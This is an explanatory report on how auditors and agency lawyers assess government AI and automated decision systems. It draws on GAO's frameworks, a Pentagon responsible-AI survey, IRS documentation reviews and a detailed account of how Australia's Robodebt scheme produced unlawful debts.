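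Auditors end the assessment by judging the data sufficiently reliable, not sufficiently reliable, or of undetermined reliability. They call reliability undetermined when they have too little information to decide, for example because a vendor restricts access or somebody has deleted the original files. Each judgement applies only to the data they need and the purpose they need it for, not to the whole database. Data can be sufficiently reliable despite errors if a reasonable person who knew of the errors would still accept the finding.

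Auditors with unreliable data can look for other evidence, use less precise wording, change the audit's objective or end the audit. They can also report the problem as a finding, which makes most sense when the agency uses the same data to make its own decisions.

GAO considers data accurate if the recorded values reflect the actual underlying information, a definition that an auditor can easily misapply to a model. If the heating model gave a claim a score of 0.91 and the log shows 0.91, the log is accurate, even if the claim was proper. An auditor could therefore find the log sufficiently reliable to report that the model flagged 400 claims in a month. Reporting 400 improper claims would be a mistake, because a flag only marks a claim as suspicious, and just 48 of the 400 were improper.

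The guidance deals mainly with structured data, meaning records with defined fields such as dates and amounts, and only some of it applies to free text. An auditor examining medical notes drafted by AI would still have to make sure that the set of notes was complete and correctly extracted, but would need other methods to judge the notes' content.

### GAO's AI Accountability Framework

The Yellow Book and the data guidance set out how strong auditors' evidence must be, but not what to ask about a model. GAO's 2021 AI framework covers those questions under four principles, which the law firm Nixon Peabody quotes in *The Government Accountability Office's framework for AI use in the government* (2021). Governance concerns the processes for managing, operating and overseeing the system. Data concerns the quality, reliability and representativeness of its inputs. Performance means producing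 results consistent with the programme's objectives, and monitoring is meant to keep the system reliable and relevant over time.

Each principle has several practices, each with questions and audit procedures. The framework also covers types of evidence to collect, according to *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability* in the INTOSAI Journal, a publication of the international organisation of national audit offices. The table applies one practice from each principle to the heating model.

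| Principle and practice | Question for the heating agency | Audit procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: define clear goals | What is the model supposed to achieve, and how would the agency know if it had? | Obtain the approved goals, check that someone could measure them, and compare them with what officers actually do with a flag |
| Data: assess the reliability of the data used to build the model | How did the developers know that the past claims labelled "improper" really were? | Trace a random sample of those claims to their case files and see who decided, and on what evidence |
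| Performance: define precise, reproducible measures | Which measure does the agency use, and would two analysts calculate the same figure? | Recalculate the latest figure from case-by-case results and compare it with the goal |
| Monitoring: set an acceptable range for drift (change in performance over time) | How far may performance fall before somebody has to act? | Obtain the limit and the monitoring records, find any month outside the limit, and check what staff did about it |

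An auditor can read the goals in an afternoon, but tracing the developers' labels could take weeks if the case files are on paper. This tracing may also reveal the most. If past officers marked claims as improper mainly because claimants failed to reply to letters, the model predicts who doesn't answer letters.

GAO included a practice if at least two sources had noted its importance, according to a GAO explanation quoted by MeriTalk. Programme officials and other experts then validated the list. This is good evidence that informed people think the practices matter, but weaker evidence that following them gives agencies better models, which GAO didn't set out to test.

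An auditor can measure an agency against the practices even though, unlike OMB's memo, they don't bind it. CIGIE's examples of acceptable criteria include expert opinions and the best practices of leading organisations. But the agency can fairly reply that nobody required it to follow the practices. A finding that rests on a statute, an OMB requirement or the agency's own contract is harder to dispute.

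GAO also left numerical thresholds to the agencies. The framework sets no acceptable error rate, drift limit or minimum test sample, and no limit on how many payments an agency may wrongly hold for each improper claim it catches. A single threshold would have made little sense, since the heating model's 12% precision may be enough for ranking claims but not for holding payments.

This flexibility, however, lets an agency escape criticism of a model's performance by never deciding what performance it wants. The auditor then has no agency standard to apply, and it is much easier to report that the standard is missing than that the model is bad. The auditor can still look for a standard elsewhere, such as a specification in the vendor's contract or a payment deadline in the programme's statute. CIGIE also accepts comparisons with earlier periods and with similar organisations. The heating model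 could naturally be compared with the payments that officers held before they had it. If 40% of those proved improper, the fall to 12% would be a serious finding even though the agency had never set a target.

GAO published the framework in June 2021, well before chat tools spread through government. GAO's web page for the framework mentions no newer edition, and GAO does not appear to have issued a version for generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. In September 2025, GAO's Carol Harris testified about generative AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs. *GAO Offers Framework for Responsible AI Use at VA* (Petersen, 2025) reports that Harris offered the department the framework's existing principles in that testimony, *Key AI Practices Could Help Address Challenges* (Harris, 2025).

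Most of the practices apply to a chat tool with little change, since somebody still has to set its goals and watch how it performs. Defining reproducible measures is harder, because a chat tool may answer the same question differently each time.

### What GAO's Pentagon survey can support

Many answers to the framework's questions will come from the people who run the system, so auditors have to be careful about how far they rely on those answers. GAO's October 2026 review of responsible AI at the Defense Department shows why. GAO surveyed ten of the department's components, each about one selected AI use, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*. The uses included tools that identify targets and process surveillance. The questions covered six tenets from the department's 2021 memo, including monitoring systems once they are in use. KJZZ's *The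 Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives several of the answers.

Three of the ten officials said they did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment. Their answers are worth reporting, because an official responsible for a targeting tool ought to know who will monitor it. But the answers show only what those three officials knew, so they don't establish that the projects had no monitoring plan. A colleague may have had one, or it may have been too soon to write one. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that some of the projects were at an early stage.

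Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the project "in an operational environment". A team that looks hard for risks will usually find some, so this is not necessarily bad news. The other four teams may have looked and found nothing, or they may not have looked. An auditor would have to read the risk assessments to find out which.

Four officials reported that their projects' requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Officials have little reason to invent an answer that reflects badly on their own projects, so this answer is more believable than the favourable one, in which most respondents reported at least initial steps to apply the tenets. However, ExecutiveGov mentions uneven readings of the responsible AI guidance within the department, so two officials with identical requirements could have disagreed about whether they were "aligned". Here too, the documents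 would show whether the requirements matched the tenets.

The survey also can't show how common these problems are among the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, because GAO selected the ten uses and they may differ from the rest. Even if GAO had drawn them at random, three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The Yellow Book permits targeted selections when auditors don't need a representative sample, as long as they don't describe the results as if they had one.

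GAO's two recommendations didn't need that kind of estimate, because meeting records, staffing records and officials with direct knowledge can establish the facts behind them. GAO asked the Defense Department to write a charter for its Responsible AI Working Council and to address staffing in the division that runs it. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the council had no charter and did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and that the division had filled three of its ten authorized posts as of February 2026.

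Testimony was useful for showing the consequences. Officials from four components told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that more collaboration could have eased. These officials are the best witnesses to the problems, but they can only guess whether a meeting would have helped.

The survey also raises a question about criteria because, as Czyz told reporters, the tenets came in a memo and not a department instruction. Czyz said the department had nonetheless signalled that they should be implemented, so GAO can reasonably measure the department against them. A finding that a project departs from the tenets means it fell short of the department's expectations, which is a milder criticism than saying it broke a rule.

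### Turning "95% accurate" into a finding

A finding normally has four parts. Criteria are what should be happening, and the condition is what the auditor found. The cause is the reason for the gap between them, and the effect is the result of that gap. GAO requires auditors to develop each part only as far as needed to meet the audit's objectives, so an audit meant only to describe the current situation can stop at the condition.

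Suppose the only sentence on performance in the heating agency's impact assessment is "The model is 95% accurate," copied from the vendor's proposal. The sentence omits most of what an auditor would need to check it, including which claims the vendor tested, which version of the model it used, who decided the correct answers, and what "accurate" measures. In the month when staff investigated every claim, the model was right about 94% of them, mostly because it did not flag proper claims. A model that never flagged anybody would have been right about 97%. The vendor may therefore have reported its figure honestly, but the figure has little relevance to whether the agency should hold a payment because of a flag.

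Suppose also that the agency's approved goals call for at least half of held payments to prove improper. The auditor could then draft this finding:

| Part | Draft statement | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | At least half of held payments should prove improper | The signed goals, with proof that they covered this use and were in force that month |
| Condition | Of 400 held payments, 48 (12%) were improper | Investigators' case files; proof that they did not know which claims the model had flagged; a log, tested for completeness, of flags and model versions; the auditor's own recalculation |
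| Cause | Managers accepted the vendor's figure and began holding payments without testing the model on the agency's claims | The contract and approval files; the vendor's test report, or its refusal to supply one; interviews with the managers, checked against emails from the time |
| Effect | 352 households with proper claims waited longer for heating money | Payment dates for those households and for comparable households whose claims the model did not flag |

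Each part can fail separately. If the investigators knew which claims the model had flagged, they may have examined those more closely, and the 12% figure would be unreliable. The comparison in the last row matters because some payments would have been late anyway. If households without a flag waited an average of 9 days and the 352 households waited 31, the auditor can attribute about 22 days to the hold.

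The cause is usually the hardest part to prove. GAO suggests that auditors consider whether the evidence supports a convincing argument that the stated cause is the key factor. In this case, the auditor has to rule out other explanations. The vendor may have built the model on claims from a state with very different applicants, or it may have recommended the model only for ranking claims, in which case the agency held payments against the vendor's advice. The missing test explains why nobody noticed that most flags were wrong, but it doesn't explain why the model flags the wrong people, and the auditor shouldn't imply that it does. The draft avoids this mistake by identifying the cause as the managers' decision to hold payments based on untested flags.

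Given that cause, the recommendation is that the agency stop holding payments on a flag alone until it has tested the model on its own claims and met its goal. CIGIE requires inspectors to address a recommendation to officials who have the authority to act on it. Here that would be the head of the allowance programme, since the data team that maintains the model probably can't change the rule on holds.

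Most auditors won't have a month of claims that staff investigated from scratch, and without one they cannot report the 12% or call the vendor's 95% false. The evidence would still support a narrower condition: "The agency could not show how the 95% figure was calculated, on which claims, or by whom." The criteria would have to be whatever rule or policy requires the agency to test the model and keep the results. The finding would report a potential effect, which GAO's standards allow, that officials may be holding proper claims without knowing how many. The recommendation would be to test the model and document the result, and the agency could satisfy it even if a careful test showed that only 12% of the flags were right.

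## What agency lawyers check before a system is used

Before a system goes live, agency counsel can ask whether anyone has tested it. They have many uses of AI to review. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) cites a federal inventory of 3,611, of which 445 are high-impact.

No single federal statute settles whether an agency may use a model, so counsel apply several laws together. How each law applies depends on facts about the software. Counsel have to get those facts from the people who built or bought the system, preferably by asking them to walk through a few real cases, from the raw data to the letter the affected person receives.

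| Question | Main federal law | What counsel read | Technical fact the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a statute authorise the decision, and this way of making it? | The programme's own statute and regulations | Delegations of authority; the design specification | What the software calculates, and whether an official can and does change the result |
| Must the criteria go through public rulemaking? | Administrative Procedure Act | Scoring rules, thresholds, instructions to staff | Whether a score settles the outcome or leaves officers free to disagree |
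| What notice, reasons and appeal do people get? | The same Act, the programme's statute, debt-collection law, constitutional due process | Draft letters; the appeal procedure | Whether staff can reproduce one person's result and explain it |
| May the agency use this data? | Privacy Act, including its computer-matching rules | Published notices about the records; matching agreements | Where each field came from and what period it describes |
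| Does the tool discriminate? | Civil rights, disability and fair-lending statutes | The list of inputs; test results by group | Whether an input stands in for a protected trait, and whether error rates differ |
| Will the agency keep the records it must? | Federal Records Act | The retention schedule | Whether the system saves the inputs, score and model version for each case |
| Can the agency get what it will need in court? | Procurement rules and the contract | Clauses on data rights, access and termination | Who holds old versions and logs, and for how long |

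### Authority and rulemaking

Congress occasionally addresses automation directly. The tax code requires an IRS supervisor to personally approve most penalties in writing, but exempts those "automatically calculated through electronic means". A lawyer reviewing a penalty model would ask whether the software calculates the penalty by itself or an examiner exercises judgement in the process.

Most statutes don't mention software. They assign a decision to an official, who can use staff and tools, and counsel check that the official still makes the decision. A statute may also prescribe a method. If it requires an agency to assess income fortnight by fortnight, a program that spreads a year's pay evenly over 26 fortnights does a different calculation. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended judges' deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, so counsel can't expect a court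 to accept a reading merely because it is reasonable.

The Administrative Procedure Act generally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and take comments before the rule binds the public. Interpretations, policy statements and internal procedures are exempt. Suppose a federal agency ran the heating-allowance model. If every claim that scored above 0.8 lost its payment, the 0.8 cutoff would look very much like a binding rule. If officers only used scores to decide which file to open first, it would look like internal procedure. The case is harder if the manual lets officers depart from the score but none of them ever does. Counsel should ask how often officers override the score, because a court may look at what officers do as well as at the manual.

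Agencies often have a good reason not to publish their criteria, since people could use them to avoid detection. Congress lets the IRS keep its standards for selecting returns to audit secret if disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. But an agency still needs an exemption that applies to withhold its criteria, and the risk that people will evade a binding rule doesn't make it an internal procedure.

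A model can also change after counsel have cleared it. If a vendor retrains the heating model and it flags 900 claims a month instead of 400, many more people lose money even though the written policy hasn't changed. Caputo proposes a "material-model-change trigger" to specify when an update amounts to amending a rule and so needs new public process. Courts have not adopted this test. Meanwhile, counsel can limit their clearance to a named version and use, and ask to see the next version before it goes live.

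### Notice, data and records

When an agency denies a written request, the Administrative Procedure Act usually requires prompt notice with a brief statement of the grounds. Before an agency deducts a debt from federal payments, debt-collection law requires written notice and a chance to inspect the agency's records and seek review within the agency. Constitutional due process may require more. Counsel should compare the draft letter with the system's output. A letter that states only "Our system identified a discrepancy" gives the recipient nothing to rebut. If the software produces only a score, someone will have to find the reason elsewhere in the file before the letter goes out.

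The Privacy Act governs records that an agency retrieves by a person's name or number. The agency must publish a notice describing each system of these records, and it may share the records only for permitted purposes. If the agency uses them to make decisions about people, it must keep them accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair.

Congress added stricter rules in 1988 for computer matching, in which agencies compare databases to check who qualifies for federal benefits or to recover overpayments. An agency generally may not cut a benefit because of a match until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found and allowed time to contest it. A board inside the agency can waive verification for some narrow kinds of reliable data. Verifying income includes confirming the amount, whether the person had access to the money, and the period when they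 had it. The rules exempt matches for tax administration, so most IRS examinations fall outside them.

Which discrimination law applies depends on who runs the programme and what it does. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers programmes that receive federal money, including many that states run. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act also covers federal agencies' own programmes, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers lending. A system can still discriminate by race after race is removed from its inputs, because a postcode can carry much of the same information. An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing laws that impose liability for unequal effects without intent. The order did not change the statutes, so counsel still have reason to ask for error rates by group.

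The Federal Records Act requires agencies to document their decisions adequately and to follow approved schedules when destroying records. A system that overwrites old scores may breach those duties. It can also hurt the agency in court, because judges normally review a decision on the administrative record, which is the material the agency had before it when it decided. If the vendor updates the model weekly and keeps no old versions, the agency may be unable to show how it reached a decision it made months earlier.

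An agency can most easily secure the rights it needs when it writes the contract. OMB's M-25-22, the April 2025 purchasing memo issued with M-25-21, directs agencies to settle data and intellectual property rights in their AI contracts, guard against dependence on one vendor, and bar vendors from training commercial models on non-public agency data without consent. It covers solicitations from about October 2025, so counsel reviewing an older purchase may find none of these terms. At a minimum, an agency needs the right to test the model, copies of logs and old versions, and the vendor's help in litigation after the contract ends.

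### What the Administrative Conference advises

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a small federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, has issued two nonbinding documents that counsel can use alongside these laws. Its December 2020 statement on agency AI discusses transparency, bias, technical capacity, procurement, data, privacy, security, oversight and who holds the power to decide. The Conference warned that staff who rely on an algorithm by reflex may in practice shift their discretion to its designer. Counsel should take this seriously because Congress gave that discretion to the official, not the designer.

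The Conference's December 2024 recommendation covers algorithmic tools in regulatory enforcement, which help agencies detect, investigate and prosecute violations. It advises agencies to assess a tool's risks, check the quality of its data and keep people overseeing it. It also favours telling the public which tools an agency uses and, where appropriate, telling a regulated party when a tool supplied a meaningful basis for an investigative step. M-25-21 doesn't require notice to the regulated party, so counsel who want to include it in a letter can cite the recommendation.

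Neither document sets accuracy targets. Caputo's proposals would give lawyers a stronger reason to ask for measurements. Agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" recording each tool's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions, which would become part of the administrative record. Courts would then defer to agencies that had audited their tools against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy. This depends on good standards for each kind of use, which Caputo accepts would take testing in each field. If the standards were poor, agencies could win deference for auditing the wrong things.

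### Privileged legal advice

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between an agency and its lawyers when the agency seeks legal advice. The agency can also withhold this advice from Freedom of Information Act requesters, unless it has openly adopted the advice as its position or otherwise given up the protection. The protection is justified because officials who expect every doubt to become public will stop asking lawyers to put doubts in writing.

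Outside reviewers often learn only that counsel cleared a system. They can't see whether an earlier lawyer reached the opposite view, or what description of the system counsel worked from. That description matters because legal advice based on an officer checking every flag doesn't cover a system in which nobody does.

Inspectors general have a right of access that extends to legal advice, and GAO's right is broad too. Members of the public, journalists and most plaintiffs have to work around attorney-client privilege. The privilege covers communications but not the underlying facts, so a reviewer can still ask what the software calculates and which version is running. The agency can also waive the privilege, and it may have to if it defends itself in court by pointing to its lawyers' approval.

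A reviewer who gets the legal advice should also ask for the question and description that officials gave the lawyer, and for any earlier or draft advice on the subject. Australian officials withheld these papers from an ombudsman in 2017, and the scheme he was investigating kept raising unlawful debts for more than two years.

### How Robodebt produced false debts

Australia's Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits, began the Robodebt programme in 2015 to recover overpayments. The software followed fixed rules, so a similar American system wouldn't appear in an AI inventory. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), examined what went wrong and made 57 recommendations.

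The department got each person's pay for a financial year, as reported by employers, from the tax office and compared it with what the person had declared while claiming benefits. If the figures differed, it told the person to go online and explain. If the person didn't reply, didn't explain the gap or accepted the tax office figure, the software divided the employer's total evenly among the fortnights in the period, according to extracts in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. If this average exceeded the permitted earnings for a fortnight, the department treated the person as overpaid for that fortnight.

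Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns in each fortnight. Suppose Mia earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then stops work to study, and for 13 fortnights she correctly declares no earnings and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Under a simplified version of the rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100 a fortnight. Her employer reports total earnings of $13,000, with dates that cover the whole year.

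| Each fortnight of study | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $500 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $200 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $300 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $200 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent debt is $2,600, and a 10% penalty brings it to $2,860, although Mia owes nothing. The amounts are invented, but a recipient in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* described much the same experience after working full-time for six months and then claiming a student payment.

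Accurate employment dates wouldn't have fixed the problem, because many people on benefits do irregular work. The Conversation cites official 2014 statistics showing that about 53% of casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next.

Before Robodebt, Human Services rarely used income averaging, and when it did, the recipient had usually agreed that the result matched their real income. Compliance officers also examined files and sought information from employers. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the department's figure themselves, sometimes with payslips about five years old. The first phase covered 866,857 possible overpayments.

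### The advice and the test from 2014

A June 2014 minute inside Human Services proposed using averaging more widely and claimed that legislation did not prevent this. The minute cited a section of the Social Security Act that allows averaging only in specific circumstances, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Human Services had not asked lawyers whether the scheme's use of averaging was lawful, and it still had no legal advice on the question by January 2017.

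The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, did ask its lawyers. Officials from the two departments discussed the idea in October 2014, and the lawyers then advised that a debt based on annual averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reports that the Royal Commission found no evidence that Social Services passed the advice on at the time.

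A 2014 Human Services analysis also compared debts calculated by averaging with debts that staff calculated by hand, and just over 95% of the amounts differed. The Attorney-General's Department's summary doesn't give the size of the differences, so some may have been small. Still, a lawyer who saw the figure would have known that averaging could not replace the fortnightly calculation the law required.

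In January 2015 Social Services told Human Services that the proposal would need new legislation. Human Services then circulated a draft ministerial brief with the references to averaging and legislative change removed. The version the social services minister, Scott Morrison, signed that February mentioned legislative change but did not make it obvious that averaging was the reason. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March didn't mention averaging and promised "no change to how income is assessed". The committee approved it on March 25.

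Officials got another warning from a pilot in May and June 2015. About 60% of the 2,600 people involved didn't respond, and averaging would be the fallback for people like them. The Royal Commission concluded from those results that about 60% of planned cases would end in debts that were probably inaccurate. Staff drafted a brief on the pilot for the head of the department, but a senior manager stopped it from going forward.

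### What the Ombudsman learned in 2017

The online system went live in July 2016, and by December complaints were increasing. On January 10, 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an investigation. According to the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman Gives Evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023), his office used its statutory powers to request documents, including legal advice.

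Social Services officials met the Ombudsman's staff on January 16 and didn't mention the 2014 advice. Two days later they asked one of the lawyers who had worked on it for new advice, which supported averaging as a last resort. The Royal Commission found that the new advice was wrong and that pressure from an official had influenced it. When the Ombudsman's office asked about the legal basis in February, staff drafted a reply with both pieces of advice attached, but the department sent only the new one.

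The Ombudsman's staff then noticed that the 2015 ministerial brief, which Human Services had given them, referred to legislative change, and they asked about it. On March 1 Social Services sent a document combining both pieces of legal advice. It falsely said that Human Services had adjusted the process in response to Social Services' concerns. Social Services withheld the instructions behind the 2014 advice, which would have shown that the lawyers had considered essentially the scheme that Human Services later ran.

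The draft report went to the departments for comment in March. Their officials also helped write the text and the recommendations, according to InDaily's *Robodebt officials 'co-wrote' Ombudsman's report* (2022), and one of them later boasted in a job application of having "shaped" the report. Auditors, including GAO, routinely let agencies comment on drafts, and factual corrections can improve a report. Taking the agency's word on the point in dispute is much riskier. The head of Social Services wrote to the Ombudsman that the scheme was operating lawfully, without checking whether his department held contrary advice, and the Ombudsman gave the letter substantial weight.

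Accounts of the Ombudsman's April 2017 report differ. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026), he determined that the scheme was consistent with legislative and policy requirements. The Royal Commission found that he had abstained from commenting on the central legal issue, and that the report's lack of clarity gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy" (quoted in The Canberra Times, *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*). The Royal Commission's account fits the evidence better, but the difference mattered little in practice because both departments cited the report as an endorsement.

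InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023) reports that Louise Macleod, a former senior official in the Ombudsman's office, later testified that the office would have publicly called for an end to the scheme if it had seen the 2014 legal advice. She was looking at papers that included 2014 emails she hadn't seen before. However, the office had received the advice itself on March 1, together with the false explanation. It therefore had two conflicting advices and a reason to doubt the newer one, but it didn't obtain an outside opinion. The Royal Commission criticised the acting Ombudsman for that, although it blamed the two departments for the deception.

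In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported on six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. It found that a Human Services manager had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials in 2015, and that a deputy secretary of Social Services had done so by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman, partly by leaving the 2014 advice out of the first reply. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including the head of Human Services, that department's chief counsel, and Morrison. It referred nobody for prosecution, partly because key admissions made to it are inadmissible in criminal proceedings.

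### How the scheme ended

On March 8, 2017, while the Ombudsman was finishing his report, a tribunal that heard benefit appeals decided that averaging was not enough to establish a debt. Human Services neither appealed nor changed the scheme. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz sent Social Services a draft advice that cast further doubt on averaging. The department paid for the advice but never had it finalised.

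The Ombudsman drafted a section on legality for a 2019 follow-up report. The new head of Human Services objected that the section might prejudice a pending court case and told him that the legal position was "not uncertain", so he removed it. Two weeks later, government lawyers advised in draft that the woman who had brought the case had good prospects. Human Services had already recalculated her debt, and the Royal Commission found that the department's strategy was to avoid a ruling on averaging.

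The Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that the averaging process was unlawful. The responsible minister learned of the opinion on October 29 and announced on November 19 that the department would stop raising debts solely on averaged income. The scheme closed completely on June 30, 2020. In a case brought by a second claimant, Deanna Amato, the Federal Court declared by consent on November 27, 2019, that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that she owed a debt, according to the law blog barnoldlaw (2021).

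The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, or roughly A$1,960 each, and wrote off debts totalling A$1.751 billion. Two young men caught up in the scheme died by suicide. The Royal Commission heard from their mothers and was confident that there had been other such deaths.

### Which check would have stopped it

Agency lawyers first ask whether the statute allows the proposed way of making decisions. When lawyers asked this about Robodebt in 2014, they identified the fault, but their advice did not reach the Cabinet committee that approved the funding. The Royal Commission recommended that any advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation should go to ministers with the proposal, along with a statement of whether the government's central legal office had reviewed and agreed with the advice. Either measure, if officials had followed it, would probably have stopped Robodebt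 in March 2015, before it raised any debts.

Officials who were ready to delete the word "averaging" might have left out the advice as well. A reviewing lawyer can guard against such omissions by refusing to work from a summary. Anyone who asked Human Services to calculate one debt by hand, for someone who had worked half the year, would have seen the averaging step, whatever the proposal called it, and could have compared the result with the law's fortnightly test. They would have known from the 95% figure that the problem was common.

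An American version would also have conflicted with the computer-matching rules if it relied on a covered match. The agency would have had to confirm when each person actually had the income before demanding the money, and averaging replaces that fact with an assumption. The agency could try to classify the exercise as exempt, so counsel would need to read the matching agreement as well as the programme's description of it.

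The Royal Commission also addressed advice that is never finalised. It recommended that departments finalise a draft within three months or record why they won't, which would have forced somebody to decide what to do about the Clayton Utz advice by November 2018. It also proposed that a department's legal division oversee replies to the Ombudsman. That looks weaker on its own, because the Royal Commission found that the chief counsel of Human Services knew of two internal advices that fell within the Ombudsman's request and took no steps to produce them. Its recommendation that departments and their staff have a statutory duty to use their best endeavours to assist the Ombudsman is more useful in such a case.

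## Checking the documents behind a system

Lawyers clear a system based on officials' description of it. Auditors can compare that description with the records the agency made while it built, tested and ran the system. Agencies and vendors give these records different names, so auditors do better to describe the information they want than to ask for a document by name. A request for "anything you have on how you tested version 3" will bring in files that a request for "the validation report" would miss.

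### Six documents to ask for

| Document | What a reviewer can establish from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | What officials expected the system to do, which risks they considered, and who accepted those risks and when | Whether the benefits arrived, and whether staff use the system as described |
| Data-quality record | Which checks staff ran on the input data, when, and with what result | Whether the model draws the right conclusions from good data |
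| Validation report | How one version performed on one set of cases, by one measure | How today's version performs on today's cases, and whether the testers' "correct" answers were correct |
| Change log | Which version ran on which dates, and who approved each change | Whether a change helped, and any changes that nobody logged |
| Monitoring results | Whether the measures that staff chose stayed within limits | Any fault that those measures don't pick up |
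| Vendor model card (a short description of a model's purpose, training data and test results) | What the vendor claims, and which uses it warns against | Whether the claims are true, and whether they hold for this agency's cases |

A data-quality record does not show whether a model's results are correct, though people often treat it as a validation report. The staff responsible for the heating-allowance model could confirm that every income field was complete, current and consistent with tax records even if most of the model's flags were wrong.

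Monitoring results can mislead in a similar way. If the heating agency tracks only how many claims the model flags, a steady 400 a month will look healthy whether 12% or 60% of the flags are right. Staff also need to know how the flagged cases turned out, which is why TIGTA recommended in a 2025 audit that the IRS include examination results when it monitors its selection models.

Auditors learn more by comparing the documents with each other. Suppose the heating agency's validation report covers version 2.1, but the change log shows that version 2.4 has been running since March. Suppose also that the impact assessment describes officers using flags to decide which claim to read first, while the staff manual requires them to hold the payment. Each document could be complete and accurate, but the agency would still have no validation of the version it runs and no impact assessment of how it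 uses the flags.

Dates matter too, because an impact assessment that an official signed six months after launch can't have influenced the decision to launch. The USDA Office of Inspector General recommended that the department finish its risk assessment, authorization decision and system impact analysis before letting an AI tool onto its network.

### Five IRS uses, one testing file

TIGTA recently checked the documents behind five high-impact AI uses at the IRS. Its report, *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, came out on September 24, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The review covered a small part of the IRS's AI inventory, which listed 225 uses by December 2025.

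Two of the five AI uses had no impact assessment. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that the IRS had assessed the other three under guidance older than M-25-21, so none of the five had an assessment made under the current rules. The older assessments may still describe the models' purposes and risks accurately, but an auditor would want to know whether the IRS had since changed the models or how staff use them.

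Managers in the IRS research and analytics unit said that as of July 2026 they had received no implementation guidance from the Treasury Department. That explains some of the delay, but M-25-21 set its April 2026 deadline for agencies directly. The IRS also had its own governance policy, which requires officials to set up processes to document and independently review every high-impact use and to measure each one's performance over time.

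TIGTA also found that four of the five uses had no records of the data checks staff said they had made. The fifth had documents covering test procedures, change management, oversight and validation. FedScoop reports that managers in the research unit agreed better documentation would help but had not made written, standard procedures a priority.

The IRS accepted both recommendations. It promised to finish impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, about seven months after OMB's deadline. Neither recommendation called for the IRS to stop any uses in the meantime, although OMB's memo requires that for uses that don't meet its requirements. The IRS also said that it had put standard data-quality processes in place on July 13, before TIGTA published. That doesn't show that anyone has applied them to the four models, so a follow-up review should ask for a completed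 record for each model.

### When staff say they did the work

If the only evidence of a data check is the staff's word, an auditor can't report that the check took place, that staff skipped it, or that the data were bad.

With more time, an auditor could find out which account is more likely. Data checks usually leave traces, such as saved queries, code or an email asking why a column of incomes is blank. The auditor could also interview two analysts separately and ask which fields they tested and how many missing values they would have accepted. If both describe the same tests and the same limit, their testimony is much more believable. If both say only that the data "looked fine", the auditor should doubt that they did much checking.

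Staff could also repeat the checks while the auditor watches, if the agency kept a copy of the data. A clean result would be good evidence that the data were fit for use, but only weak evidence that anyone had checked them before the model went live. Likewise, a memo that staff write at the auditor's request may be honest and useful, but it records what they remember when they write it.

TIGTA wrote that a lack of written procedures "may result in inaccurate, biased, or unreliable AI outputs". "May" is the right word, because a review of documents doesn't measure the outputs.

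Unwritten checks are also easy to lose. If the analyst who checked the data leaves, the next auditor will have only a secondhand account of the check. Besides the 63 employees with AI work who left the IRS research unit, three of its directors who had been heavily involved in AI resigned in May 2025, according to FedScoop. The Washington Times (2026) reports that some departures left the IRS unsure whether particular projects were active, paused or canceled.

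### Could another analyst run the model?

GAO had found a different documentation problem at the IRS two years earlier, when it reviewed the AI models that pick returns for the National Research Program's audits. The IRS uses these audits mainly to estimate the tax gap, the difference between the taxes people owe and the taxes they pay on time.

According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the models replaced an older sampling method. The IRS first sorts returns into groups by features such as reported income and self-employment. The models then score each return for the risk that the taxpayer got something wrong and how much the tax might change. For each tax year from 2019 to 2021, the IRS drew 1,500 returns at random from subgroups, so that every return had some chance of selection. For 2019 and 2021, it added 2,500 returns that the models rated likely to produce a large change in tax.

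The IRS had many documents about these models, but GAO concluded that no set of them was complete enough for an analyst to run or update the models. The finished technical papers included an instruction to split the data before running the models but no explanation of how to do it. Draft papers described several possible designs and the reasons for each, but officials had not recorded which ones they chose. Officials told GAO that they had validated the models when they first developed them, but they had no finished method for validating them again after an update.

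This is a much better test than checking titles off a list. A reviewer who did only that would have found technical papers, design justifications and a record of the 2023 update, and might have stopped there.

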